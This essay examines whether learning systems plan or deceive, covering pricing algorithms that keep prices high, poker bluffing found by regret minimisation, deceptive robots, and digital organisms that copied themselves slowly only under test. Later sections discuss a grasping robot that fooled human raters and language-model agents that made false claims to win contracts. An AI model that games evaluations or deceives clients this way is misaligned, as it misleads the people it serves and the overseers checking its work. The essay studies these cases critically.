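Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that as the learner's steps become very small and frequent, its path approaches the one given by the replicator equation. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate this by shrinking every change to a thousandth of its size. When two such learners play the prisoner's dilemma, or a game in which one player wants their coins to match and the other wants them to differ, their paths lie on the equation's curves.

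The replicator equation always takes the population to A, but an individual learner that takes large steps may never try A. Each time the learner in the example picks B, its probability of choosing A shrinks by 30%. The chance that it always picks B is 0.6 × 0.72 × 0.804 × …, or about 22%.

Small steps make such accidents rare, though learning can still drift away from the equation in the long run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the guarantee for Cross's rule over any fixed length of time. It also describes two learners playing rock–paper–scissors with the multiplicative-weights algorithm. In continuous time they would circle the equal mix of the three moves indefinitely. With steps of finite size they spiral outwards, and one learner's probability of playing rock goes from 40% to 14% in 2,000 rounds.

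*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) shows how Cross's rule relates to gradient ascent, which adjusts a policy towards higher reward. Both favour actions with above-average rewards, but Cross's rule multiplies each action's change by the probability of choosing it. With two actions, the same advantage in reward therefore changes the policy about 25 times more slowly when the better action has a probability of 1% than when it has a probability of 50%. A rare action becomes more common slowly for the same reason that a rare gene spreads slowly in a population.

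None of these learners takes into account that its opponent is learning too. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 learners and compared a plain gradient method with one that accounts for how an opponent will learn in response. The second method promoted cooperation in a game where two hunters catch a stag only if both try, but delayed it in the hawk–dove game.

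### Random trials that serve a plan

Planning can involve randomness. For years, strong Go programs chose their moves with the help of random games, or *playouts*. To judge a move, the program simulates it and then plays the rest of the game at random for both sides, many times over. If 1,000 playouts after one move produce 540 wins and 1,000 after another produce 470, it chooses the first. Luck typically shifts each count by about 16, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

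A Go program that uses playouts is planning, even though it picks each move within a playout without foresight and, like random search, keeps what scores well. It runs these trials in a model of the game, before choosing a real move, to compare what would follow from different moves. The rules of Go are its world model, and winning is its represented goal.

The quality of a plan found through simulated games depends on how closely the simulated opponent resembles the real one. Suppose a move wins against 49 of the opponent's 50 possible replies and loses to the other one. A random opponent picks that reply only 2% of the time, so the move looks excellent, but a strong player would find it at once. Programs that use *Monte Carlo tree search* reduce this problem by recording which replies have worked well for the opponent and trying those more often, so the simulated opponent gradually becomes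 less random and more capable.

### Pricing programs and the forced price cut

In the example of the two shops, the rival followed a fixed rule. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let both sides learn. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry, *Q*, for every action in every situation. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from the action, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the program updates the entry it has just used:

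new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* is the weight on the future. The program normally takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes acts at random to explore.

With some invented numbers, it is easy to see how such a table can come to favour high prices. Suppose a high price earns 0.30 in every period and *δ* is 0.95, so that its entry is 0.30/0.05 = 6.0. The entry for a price cut stands at 6.2, because cuts paid well earlier in training. The program cuts, earns 0.36, and finds itself in a situation whose best entry is only 5.8, since its rival now charges less. If *α* is 0.15, the entry for the cut falls to

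0.85 × 6.2 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 5.8) ≈ 6.15.

After six such cuts the entry is below 6.0, and the program keeps its price unchanged. The rival's retaliation appears in the table only as a lower number. An entry is a kind of forecast, but it doesn't predict what the rival will do, so the program's behaviour is much closer to a habit than to a plan.

In the main experiments, two programs chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each had access only to the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often. The researchers ran this 1,000 times for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration setting.

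The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopoly would earn. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, the figure was about 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers let each pair finish learning, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%.

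The program that had cut its price also took part in the price war. When it regained control, its rival's last price was still high, but it usually kept its own price low. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that it was anticipating the punishment. There may be a simpler explanation. If low prices had earned the most during training whenever one price was low and the other high, a low price would have the highest entry in the table for that situation, and the program would choose it without needing any expectation about its rival.

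Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma sustain cooperation if they forget slowly and give future rewards a lot of weight. They do this by repeating an action that has gone well and switching after one that has gone badly, a simple rule that involves no plan.

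### Do the high prices depend on punishment?

Economists distinguish *genuine* collusion among learning programs, where a scheme of reward and punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, from *spurious* collusion, where undercutting would be profitable but the programs have failed to discover this, as with the learners above that never try action A. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses spurious collusion among Q-learners, which lock in high prices and never learn the value of undercutting their rivals. It cites earlier work by Abada and Lambin, who attributed outcomes that merely seem collusive to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms.

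Several findings support the sceptics. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier studies had linked to spurious collusion: the programs explore little, they update only the entries for prices they actually chose, and they often choose the same price as each other. It adds that the timing of price changes matters. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude in some standard models. It also notes little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

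The programs' cooperation is also fragile. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), prices become competitive again when trained programs meet opponents they did not train with. The paper also describes exploration in these experiments as costless, because the researchers count only the profits made after learning has ended. A real firm would lose money on the bad prices it tried while learning. *Artificial Collusion*, in the journal *Management Science*, objects that for this cooperation to arise, competitors would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which almost amounts to a cartel agreement.

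Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. If high prices came only from poor learning, they should persist when punishment is impossible or pointless. When they lowered *δ* to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the coarse grid of prices. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, also made only modest gains. In about half of the 1,000 runs at the main settings, each program's policy was the best possible reply to the other's.

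In their follow-up, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues made the rival harder to observe. They found that Q-learners still start price wars when prices are low, even if the cause is weak demand and nobody has undercut. Economic theory predicts the same of rational firms, because a firm that excused every low price as bad luck would not deter its rivals from undercutting.

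The programs also learn slowly. At one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,000 years if prices change daily, or eight years if they change every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in the same kind of market, with each again playing a best response to the other, though only in some runs. According to the paper, a program cannot learn to collude while its rival is choosing at random, because a random rival does not punish anything.

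*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced price cut experiment and suggested that the programs might simply be returning to their usual prices after a shock. Calvano and colleagues had already argued against this explanation. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both programs dropped their prices below the forced level before recovering, which makes sense as punishment but is odd if they were only returning to their usual prices.

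Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the original pattern and then tested the policies with learning switched off. They conclude that the return to high prices does not by itself show that the programs have a punishment mechanism. The apparent punishment deters only a kind of price cut that no optimising firm would choose. In their view, high prices persist because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

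This is hard to reconcile with the original calculations by Calvano and colleagues, which found that, at every setting, switching to the best possible reply to each learned policy would have raised a program's discounted profits by no more than 1.2% on average. On those figures, the programs had little improvement left to find. The high prices are well established, but their explanation is now in serious doubt.

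Whether the behaviour is strategic depends on how this dispute is resolved. A high price is strategic if a rival's response would make undercutting unprofitable. If undercutting would be profitable but the programs have not learned to do it, the high price is a mistake they share. Neither explanation requires a plan, so a high price alone does not show that there was one.

### Selection, control and prediction

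The methods in this section have much in common, and two essays propose ways to divide them. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski separates processes that can try many options from those that get only one attempt. A typical selection process repeatedly builds a candidate and measures how good it is, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Every turn it makes has consequences, and it cannot go back.

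Demski uses "selection" more broadly than biologists do. The term includes a chess program's search, because the program examines many moves before it plays one. To its opponent, the same program is a controller, because each move it plays is final. Controllers often contain a selection process or were designed by one.

The same learning algorithm can also be either a selection process or a controller, depending on how it is used. When a Q-learner trains in a simulation, its bad prices lose no money and only the finished policy matters, so the training is a selection process. If a shop ran the same program on real customers, every price would affect the shop's earnings, and the program would be a controller. Demski makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in general, which researchers devised for systems that learn while in use but now mostly use to produce finished systems.

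*Optimisation*, the later essay, distinguishes things that achieve an outcome by predicting how to bring it about from things that achieve it because a process has selected them for doing so. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system uses prediction, while bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic through selection. *Optimisation* warns against treating a selected behaviour as intended, and against expecting it to work in unfamiliar conditions.

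The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Tries out several options | Follows a single path |
|---|---|---|
| Without predicting results | Flipping switches, hand weeding | A thermostat |
| By predicting results | Chess search, Go playouts | A missile that steers by a model of its target's path |

The second distinction is more useful for telling plans from habits, because a plan depends on prediction. But the split isn't clean. Several readers of the essay suggested that prediction often involves selection inside the system, as when a Go program discards moves that do badly in playouts. *Optimisation* itself lists mixed cases, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead during training and adjusts its policy to match what the search finds.

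### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Gradient descent makes only small changes to a single network at each step, rather than culling a population of candidates. Demski still counts this as selection, because the trainer cares about the final network and not the intermediate ones.

*Optimisation* also lists gradient descent as selective when it trains a program on Atari video games. A reader objected that the other examples involve a varied population, some of which survives, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another reader replied that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the possible small steps, and that both it and selection from a population move through a huge space of designs with little or no foresight.

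The mathematics only partly supports the second reader. Whitelam and colleagues showed that mutating a network and keeping harmless changes is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent, but the noise around that average differs. Random mutations scatter equally in all directions, whereas the noise in ordinary training comes from using a small sample of examples at each step and can push certain weights up and down together. Kaisers and colleagues likewise found that Cross's rule and gradient ascent share a core but treat rare actions differently.

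A further reason for doubt is that selection, as defined earlier, does not predict which variants will do better, whereas a gradient is a prediction of sorts. It indicates, before the weights change, how a tiny change would affect the error. But it covers only the error on examples already at hand and is reliable only for small steps. It does not describe an opponent or account for a benefit that lies beyond a temporary loss.

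Whether gradient training counts as selection also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, and the gradient step makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The actions are the variants, so the process fits the definition even though there is only one network. A network that learns to reproduce supplied examples need not try anything out, so calling its training selection stretches the word further, though neither kind of training depends on whether the network ends up with a goal.

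The 20 switches show how much random search and trial-and-error learning have in common in practice. Suppose a policy sets each switch correctly with a probability of one half, and a gradient method adjusts these probabilities. If the score is the number of correct switches, raising one probability by 0.01 raises the expected score by 0.01, which gives the method a clear slope to follow. If only the full combination scores a point, the same change raises the expected score by 0.01 × 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.00000002. A learner that estimates this slope from its own trials will score zero until it happens to get all 20 switches right, which takes about a million tries on average.

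## Bluffing and deception without an intention to deceive

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn treated bluffing as arithmetic, though people tend to explain it by nerve and psychology. He reduced poker to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, so that he could work out every optimal strategy for both players.

### Three-card poker

Each player puts 1 unit into the pot and draws a card. The first player either bets 1 more unit or checks, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second player can bet or check. If both check, the higher card takes the pot. A player who faces a bet must call, by adding 1 unit and comparing cards, or fold and lose the unit already in the pot.

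After the first player checks, the second player should bet with a 3, which cannot lose, and may as well check with a 2, because the first player would call a bet only with a 3. The decision is harder with a 1, which loses to either of the other cards. Checking loses 1 unit for certain, while betting loses 2 if the first player calls but wins 1 if the first player has a 2 and folds.

Suppose the first player holds the 2 and checks in 600 hands. The second player has the 3 in 300 of them and always bets it, and has the 1 in the other 300. The first player's total winnings depend on how often the second player bluffs:

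| Bluffs in the 300 hands with a 1 | If the first player always folds | If the first player always calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −300 |
| 100 | −200 | −200 |
| 200 | −400 | −100 |
| 300 | −600 | 0 |

If the second player bluffs 100 times, the first player faces 400 bets. Folding every time loses 400 units. Calling every time loses 2 units to each of the 300 threes and wins 2 from each of the 100 bluffs, which is also a net loss of 400. Either way, the first player wins 200 units from the hands in which the second player checks a 1, so the overall loss is 200.

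If the second player bluffs with probability *b*, a bet comes from a 1 with probability *b*/(1 + *b*). Calling with the 2 then earns (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*) on average, and folding earns −1. The two are equal when *b* is 1/3, so the first player gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The first player does better by folding every 2 if the second player bluffs less often than that, and by calling with every 2 if the second player bluffs more often.

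The second player sometimes bluffs when the first player holds the 3, and loses an extra unit each time. Over an equal number of hands in which the first player holds the 3, the second player gives back 100 of the 200 units this way. The second player still comes out ahead, and wins an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand when both sides play their best.

The first player has a similar problem with the 2. One of the first player's optimal strategies is to check every card and call with the 2 one time in three. Against that strategy, the second player loses 1 unit on average when holding the 1, whether they bluff or check. Bluffing with the 1 helps the second player when they bet with the 3, because an opponent who has to allow for bluffs will sometimes call that bet too.

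Kuhn also varied the stakes. If the ante is *a* and the bet is *B*, the second player should bluff with probability *B*/(2*a* + *B*), so raising the bet from 1 to 1.5 antes raises the bluffing rate from 33% to 43%. Bluffing stops once the bet reaches two antes, because losses to an opponent holding a 3 cancel any gain from folds.

### How adding up regrets produces a bluff

A program can arrive at the one-in-three bluff by *regret matching*, without anyone solving these equations. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by taking that action instead of the one it took. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

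*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues) extended this idea to games with many decisions. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), keeps separate regret totals for every information set. It weights each new regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it.

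In a reduced version of Kuhn's game, for example, the first player always checks. The only open choices are whether the second player bluffs with a 1 and whether the first player calls with a 2. Both start at 50%. In the first round, bluffing would have lost an average of 1.25 units and checking 1 unit, while the even mixture lost 1.125. The total for checking therefore becomes 0.125 and the total for bluffing −0.125. By the same rule, the first player's totals shift in favour of calling.

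| Round | Second player bluffs with a 1 | First player calls with a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4–6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

In the second round nobody bluffs, so only a player holding a 3 bets. Calling therefore always loses, and the total for folding grows. By the fourth round the first player folds every 2. A bluff would now lose 0.5 on average, while not bluffing loses 1, so the total for bluffing rises by 0.5 a round until it is positive. The second player then starts to bluff, which soon makes calling worthwhile again.

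The strategy in any single round can be poor, but Neller and Lanctot (2013) stress in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that the average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' average regret is below some number *ε*, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by departing from the average strategies. Here the average rate of bluffing approaches one in three.

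The weighting matters because a bet gives information about the bettor's card. At Kuhn's bluffing rate, a player who holds a 2 and faces a bet should consider the opponent three times as likely to hold a 3 as a 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an implementation for Kuhn poker that gave the opponent's possible cards equal weight and stalled without reaching the equilibrium.

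Unlike hand weeding, CFR needs a world model, in this case the rules of the game, to calculate what a bluff would have earned. The finished strategy can be used without that model. It is a table that gives a probability for each action in each information set, and a program can follow it by looking up its card and drawing a random number. In Kuhn's game, the entry for a 1 after a check would be "bet, 33%".

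Other kinds of search find such strategies too. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) applied CFR and a genetic algorithm to a poker game devised by John von Neumann. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidate strategies and keeps the better ones. CFR arrived at one of the game's many equilibrium strategies more or less at random. The genetic algorithm came close to an "admissible" one, which in game theory normally means that no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

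In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg trained a CFR program against a Q-learner that used a neural network in place of a table. The programs played Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with one private card each and one shared card, extended to a full deck. After 100,000 training games, the researchers recorded another 100,000 and counted a raise as a bluff if the player had no pair and a card below 10. Both programs bluffed, although nobody had taught them to. The CFR program bluffed more often, but the success rates were close, with 36% of its bluffs and 34% of the Q-learner's making the opponent fold at once.

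This is a loose count of bluffs, because a weak card raised before the shared card appears could still make a pair, and a poorly trained program may raise by mistake. Under a stricter measure, based on the hands with which players usually made the same raise, there were fewer bluffs but similar success rates of 37% and 39%. The Q-learner is the more informative case because it had no model of the rules to calculate with. Its network estimated what each action would earn, and raising a weak hand sometimes had the highest estimate.

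### Tables and look-ahead in Libratus and Pluribus

Full-sized poker has too many situations to cover in a table, so a common remedy is to group similar hands. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bets from nearly 10¹⁸ game states to about 1.65 × 10¹², then ran 2 billion rounds in under 14 days. Within this simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with the 750 thousandths lost by a player who always folds.

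Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, combined such a table with look-ahead. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* calls Libratus's solution of the simplified game the "blueprint". According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the blueprint came from a form of CFR that samples parts of the game instead of going through all of it. During the first half of a hand, Libratus looked up its moves in the blueprint, which had taken millions of core hours to calculate, as *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) notes.

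From the third of the four betting rounds, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, and recalculated it after every further bet by its opponent. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that this look-ahead used CFR+, a variant of regret minimisation, to solve the remaining parts of the game. Another module used the opponents' bet sizes to find gaps in the blueprint and improve it as the competition went on. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, contrasts this with the usual practice of looking for an opponent's mistakes, which can leave a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy.

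Pluribus, their later program for six players, relied less on its table. It computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, needed only this blueprint for the first betting round. After that, it searched several moves ahead but not to the end of the game. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, say that it plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies.

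Libratus could therefore produce two bluffs in the same hand in different ways. It chose an early bluff by lookup, like the noughts and crosses program that copies another program's choices, but planned a later one by using a model of the game to compare what different bets would win. Even then, the calculation needed only the probability that the opponent would fold, and did not have to represent the opponent as holding a false belief.

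### Deception with and without intention

Biologists need a definition of deception that does not depend on what an animal is thinking. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define deception by three requirements. A receiver registers a signal from a sender, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition held, and that condition does not hold.

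The standard example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which answers the flashes of a male of another species with the reply that a female of his own species would give. When he approaches, she eats him. Her flash is deceptive, whatever goes on in her nervous system, because it prompts an approach that would be appropriate if the flash came from a mate, and that approach benefits her.

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms restates the idea in terms of probabilities. A signal carries misinformation if it makes a false state of affairs more probable or the true one less probable. Skyrms calls systematic misinformation deception when it benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

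The bluff in Kuhn poker is an example of deception that doesn't require an intention to deceive. A first player holding the 2 should put the probability that the second player has the 3 at 1/2 before the second player bets, and at 3/4 afterwards. If the second player has the 1, the bet has moved that estimate away from the truth, and folding then costs the first player a pot that the 2 would have won.

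But a first player who knows Kuhn's solution has made no mistake. Such a player estimates a 3/4 chance that the bettor holds a 3, and three quarters of such bets do come from a 3. The bet misleads only in the individual hands where it is a bluff. Similarly, approaching flashes is a good rule for a male firefly as long as enough of them come from real mates. If *Photuris* females became too common, selection would favour more cautious males.

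In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis agree that an account of deception should cover fireflies but argue that Skyrms's formula is seriously flawed. One well-known difficulty arises when there are three possibilities. Suppose a bird thinks a snake, a cat and a hawk equally likely, and a signal correctly rules out the snake. The probability of a hawk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the predator is a cat, the signal has made a false state more probable and so counts as misinformation, although the bird is now closer to the truth. A test of whether the signal makes the receiver's estimates less accurate overall could avoid this problem. Kuhn's bluff still counts as misleading on that test, because with only two possible cards, raising the probability of the wrong one always lowers the probability of the right one.

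In the older philosophical tradition, deception requires an intention. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, follows this tradition and defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. To apply this to machines, the paper defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have served it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

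Suppose the first player calls with a 2 only one time in ten. Bluffing with a 1 is now better than checking it, and the whole advantage comes from the first player's folds. If the first player were going to give up the pot regardless, the second player could check and do just as well. The bluff therefore passes the test for intention, even if the second player is a program that looks up its moves in a table. The test uses a much weaker notion of intention than Bratman's, on which an intention is a commitment that guides later reasoning, since such a program has no commitments and does no reasoning.

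The test is of little use at Kuhn's equilibrium, because bluffing and checking both lose 1 unit on average, so there is no advantage to attribute to the folds. The formal definition of a bluff in Začiragić and colleagues has the same problem. It requires the bet to misrepresent the hand and to earn more than the passive alternative, so it would exclude the second player's bluff in Kuhn's solution.

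For the firefly, the answer depends on whether we consider the population or the individual. If males came anyway, and flashing reduced survival or reproduction, selection would probably remove the flash over many generations, but an individual female might continue to flash all her life. The counterfactual therefore describes what the flash is *for*, in the sense that selection kept it because of its effect, but it doesn't show that she aims at anything.

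*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both kinds of definition and treats them as ends of a scale. It defines deception by its effect, as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs. *Strategic* deception also requires that the system pursue an objective, represent misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and select the output on that basis. The same statement could be produced either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the statement itself. By these definitions, a lookup table for Kuhn poker is at most deceptive in effect, while a person who thinks "if I bet now, she will believe I have the 3" and bets for that reason is deceiving strategically.

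### Robots that kept food to themselves

Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved deceptive signals in robots and published the experiment in 2007 as *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Groups of robots foraged in an arena with a food source and a poison source, which looked alike from a distance. Each robot had a blue lamp that the others could see, and a small neural network that linked its sensors to its wheels and lamp. An artificial genome set the strengths of the network's connections. The robots that did best passed on their genomes, with mutations, to the next generation.

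The researchers varied whether the robots in a group were genetically similar and whether selection favoured successful groups or successful individuals. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots were similar or when selection favoured successful groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up away from the food. Other robots still tended to approach the light, and these groups collected less food than groups that could not signal.

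*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, a 2009 follow-up by Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller, is the main source for stories about robots that learned to hide food. "Information suppression" is a more exact description. The robots began by flashing at random. As they became better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, and their combined light attracted others. Space at the food was limited, so robots that flashed less near it faced less competition and left more descendants.

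The robots never stopped signalling completely. As the light became a worse guide to food, other robots gained less from following it, so a robot gained less from keeping its own light off. Selection against flashing weakened until mutation could balance it, which left a good deal of variation in how the robots used their lights.

Lighting up away from food fits Searcy and Nowicki's definition because it is a misleading signal that benefits the sender. Staying dark near food, by contrast, gives the receiver no signal. Shi and colleagues would class it as omission, which can also mislead, but a robot that sees no light may just remain uninformed. The robots in both experiments didn't need to represent their rivals, because a connection that switched the lamp off near food was enough.

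### Organisms that failed to copy themselves during tests

Some digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly only during tests. Kovařík and colleagues credit this result to a team led by Claus Wilke, which studied how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. But the detailed account comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, a member of that team, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues.

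Ofria wanted to study mutations without letting the organisms become faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stopped rising for a while, as expected, but then began to climb again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the ordinary ones. Copying rates still rose, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test.

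This resembles a mixed strategy in poker. In a simple model, an organism that uses its fast behaviour with probability *q* passes the test with probability 1 − *q* and afterwards gains in proportion to *q*. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is one half. Mutants with better values of *q* left more copies, so the organisms did not have to calculate the best value. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

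As far as anyone knows, the organisms had no representation of an experimenter. They needed only a rule that linked certain inputs to not copying. Ofria's test removed the variants it could detect, as hand weeding did with barnyard grass.

### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

The simulated hand comes from a method that trains a program on human judgements. People watch pairs of short video clips and pick the clip in each pair that shows better behaviour. A second program learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the first program's reward. Kovařík and colleagues credit the example to Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper introduced the method for modern neural networks. The hand appears in *Learning from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI blog post that announced that work.

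According to the post, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post doesn't report how often this happened or analyze the network, so the example is more an illustration than an experiment.

Later descriptions often go further. Kovařík and colleagues, for example, write that the algorithm learned to deceive the evaluators by pretending to grasp the object. "Pretending" suggests that the program represented a real grasp and chose to imitate it. To explain the reported facts, we need only assume that evaluators approved clips of the hand in front of the object, so training strengthened whatever produced them. Partial success may well have helped, because a hand that overlaps the object on screen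 looks closer to a grasp than one off to the side.

This is still functional deception. The position misled the evaluators into rewarding it, and those rewards made it persist. If the evaluators had watched from two angles, it would have earned no reward. The robots' dark lamps and the organisms' slow copying likewise helped them only because of how a rival or a test responded.

### Language-model agents that revise their own instructions

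Unlike the programs in these cases, language models can describe what they are doing, which makes a more recent experiment look like better evidence of intention. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully offer what the client wants.

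The client, played by another language model, saw only what the bidders wrote. An auditing model also saw each bidder's true profile and counted false claims. Its judgements agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

After a session of five rounds, an agent read the record, wrote a reflection on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. In the "neutral" version, the prompt asked only how it could do better. Other versions urged honesty or encouraged deception. Before this revision, agents whose instructions did not mention deception won between 2% and 10% of contracts. Afterwards they won between 20% and 48%. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood also rose, for instance from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok 4.

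Ying and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and there was no population in which to test whether a rare honest strategy could invade. The revision was also closer to planning than to selection. Each agent wrote a single new version because its reflection suggested that the version would work, instead of trying variants and keeping the ones that did better.

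"Emerges" is also too strong, because the agents were already deceptive before any revision, and revision made them only somewhat more so. Even without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before revision and in 90% to 98% afterwards.

Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but neither bidder won more than 12% of the single-turn contests that supply the "before" figures. In these contests, the share of sessions containing a falsehood should also equal the share of turns containing a falsehood, but the reported values for GPT-5 are 94% and 64%. The large rise in win rates may therefore partly reflect how the researchers measured them.

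The comparison with honesty has a similar weakness, because the agents urged to be honest still made false claims and so hardly tested how honesty fares. These agents could do very well, and one based on Gemini won every contract in the scenarios where it had revised its instructions. But the auditor counted over five false claims per session from the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents, compared with about 3.7 under neutral revision. Ying and colleagues describe this as greater rhetorical intensity, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

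Strategies that agents developed when encouraged to deceive also transferred better. In nine new scenarios, the deception-guided Gemini and Qwen agents won every contract, while the honesty-guided Qwen agent won 67%. This is weak evidence that deception generalises better than honesty, because there were few scenarios and the honesty-guided agents were not actually honest.

### Can the reflections show that the deception was deliberate?

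Ying and colleagues looked for intent in what the agents wrote. Under neutral revision, they classified the Gemini agent as explicitly choosing deception in 80% of its turns and the Qwen agent in 60%. When they asked the agents to judge their own statements, the agents identified every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. One agent wrote that it had misled the other side about its alternatives but called this bluffing, a normal practice in bargaining.

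The reflections deserve some weight because they shape the instructions an agent follows in its next session. If an agent writes that a false delivery date would win the contract, adds this to its instructions and then offers a false date, the text contains an objective, a means of reaching it and a choice based on that means. This seems to meet Shi and colleagues' requirements for strategic deception, at least if one treats the model and its written instructions as a single system.

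The researchers analysed intent only in the setting where the prompt told the agents that they could misrepresent their costs or capabilities if that helped them to win. An agent that then writes about choosing to deceive may be applying its instructions or just repeating them. In most sessions, the agents had also made false claims before they wrote any reflection, so the reflections cannot explain how those claims arose.

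Recognising a falsehood afterwards is even weaker evidence of an intention to deceive. An agent given its true profile can compare that profile with its bid, as the auditor did. This shows that the agent can detect the discrepancy, which counts against simple confusion, but not that it represented the discrepancy when it wrote the bid or chose the claim because it would mislead. Shi and colleagues caution more generally that training rewards explanations that sound plausible, and that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

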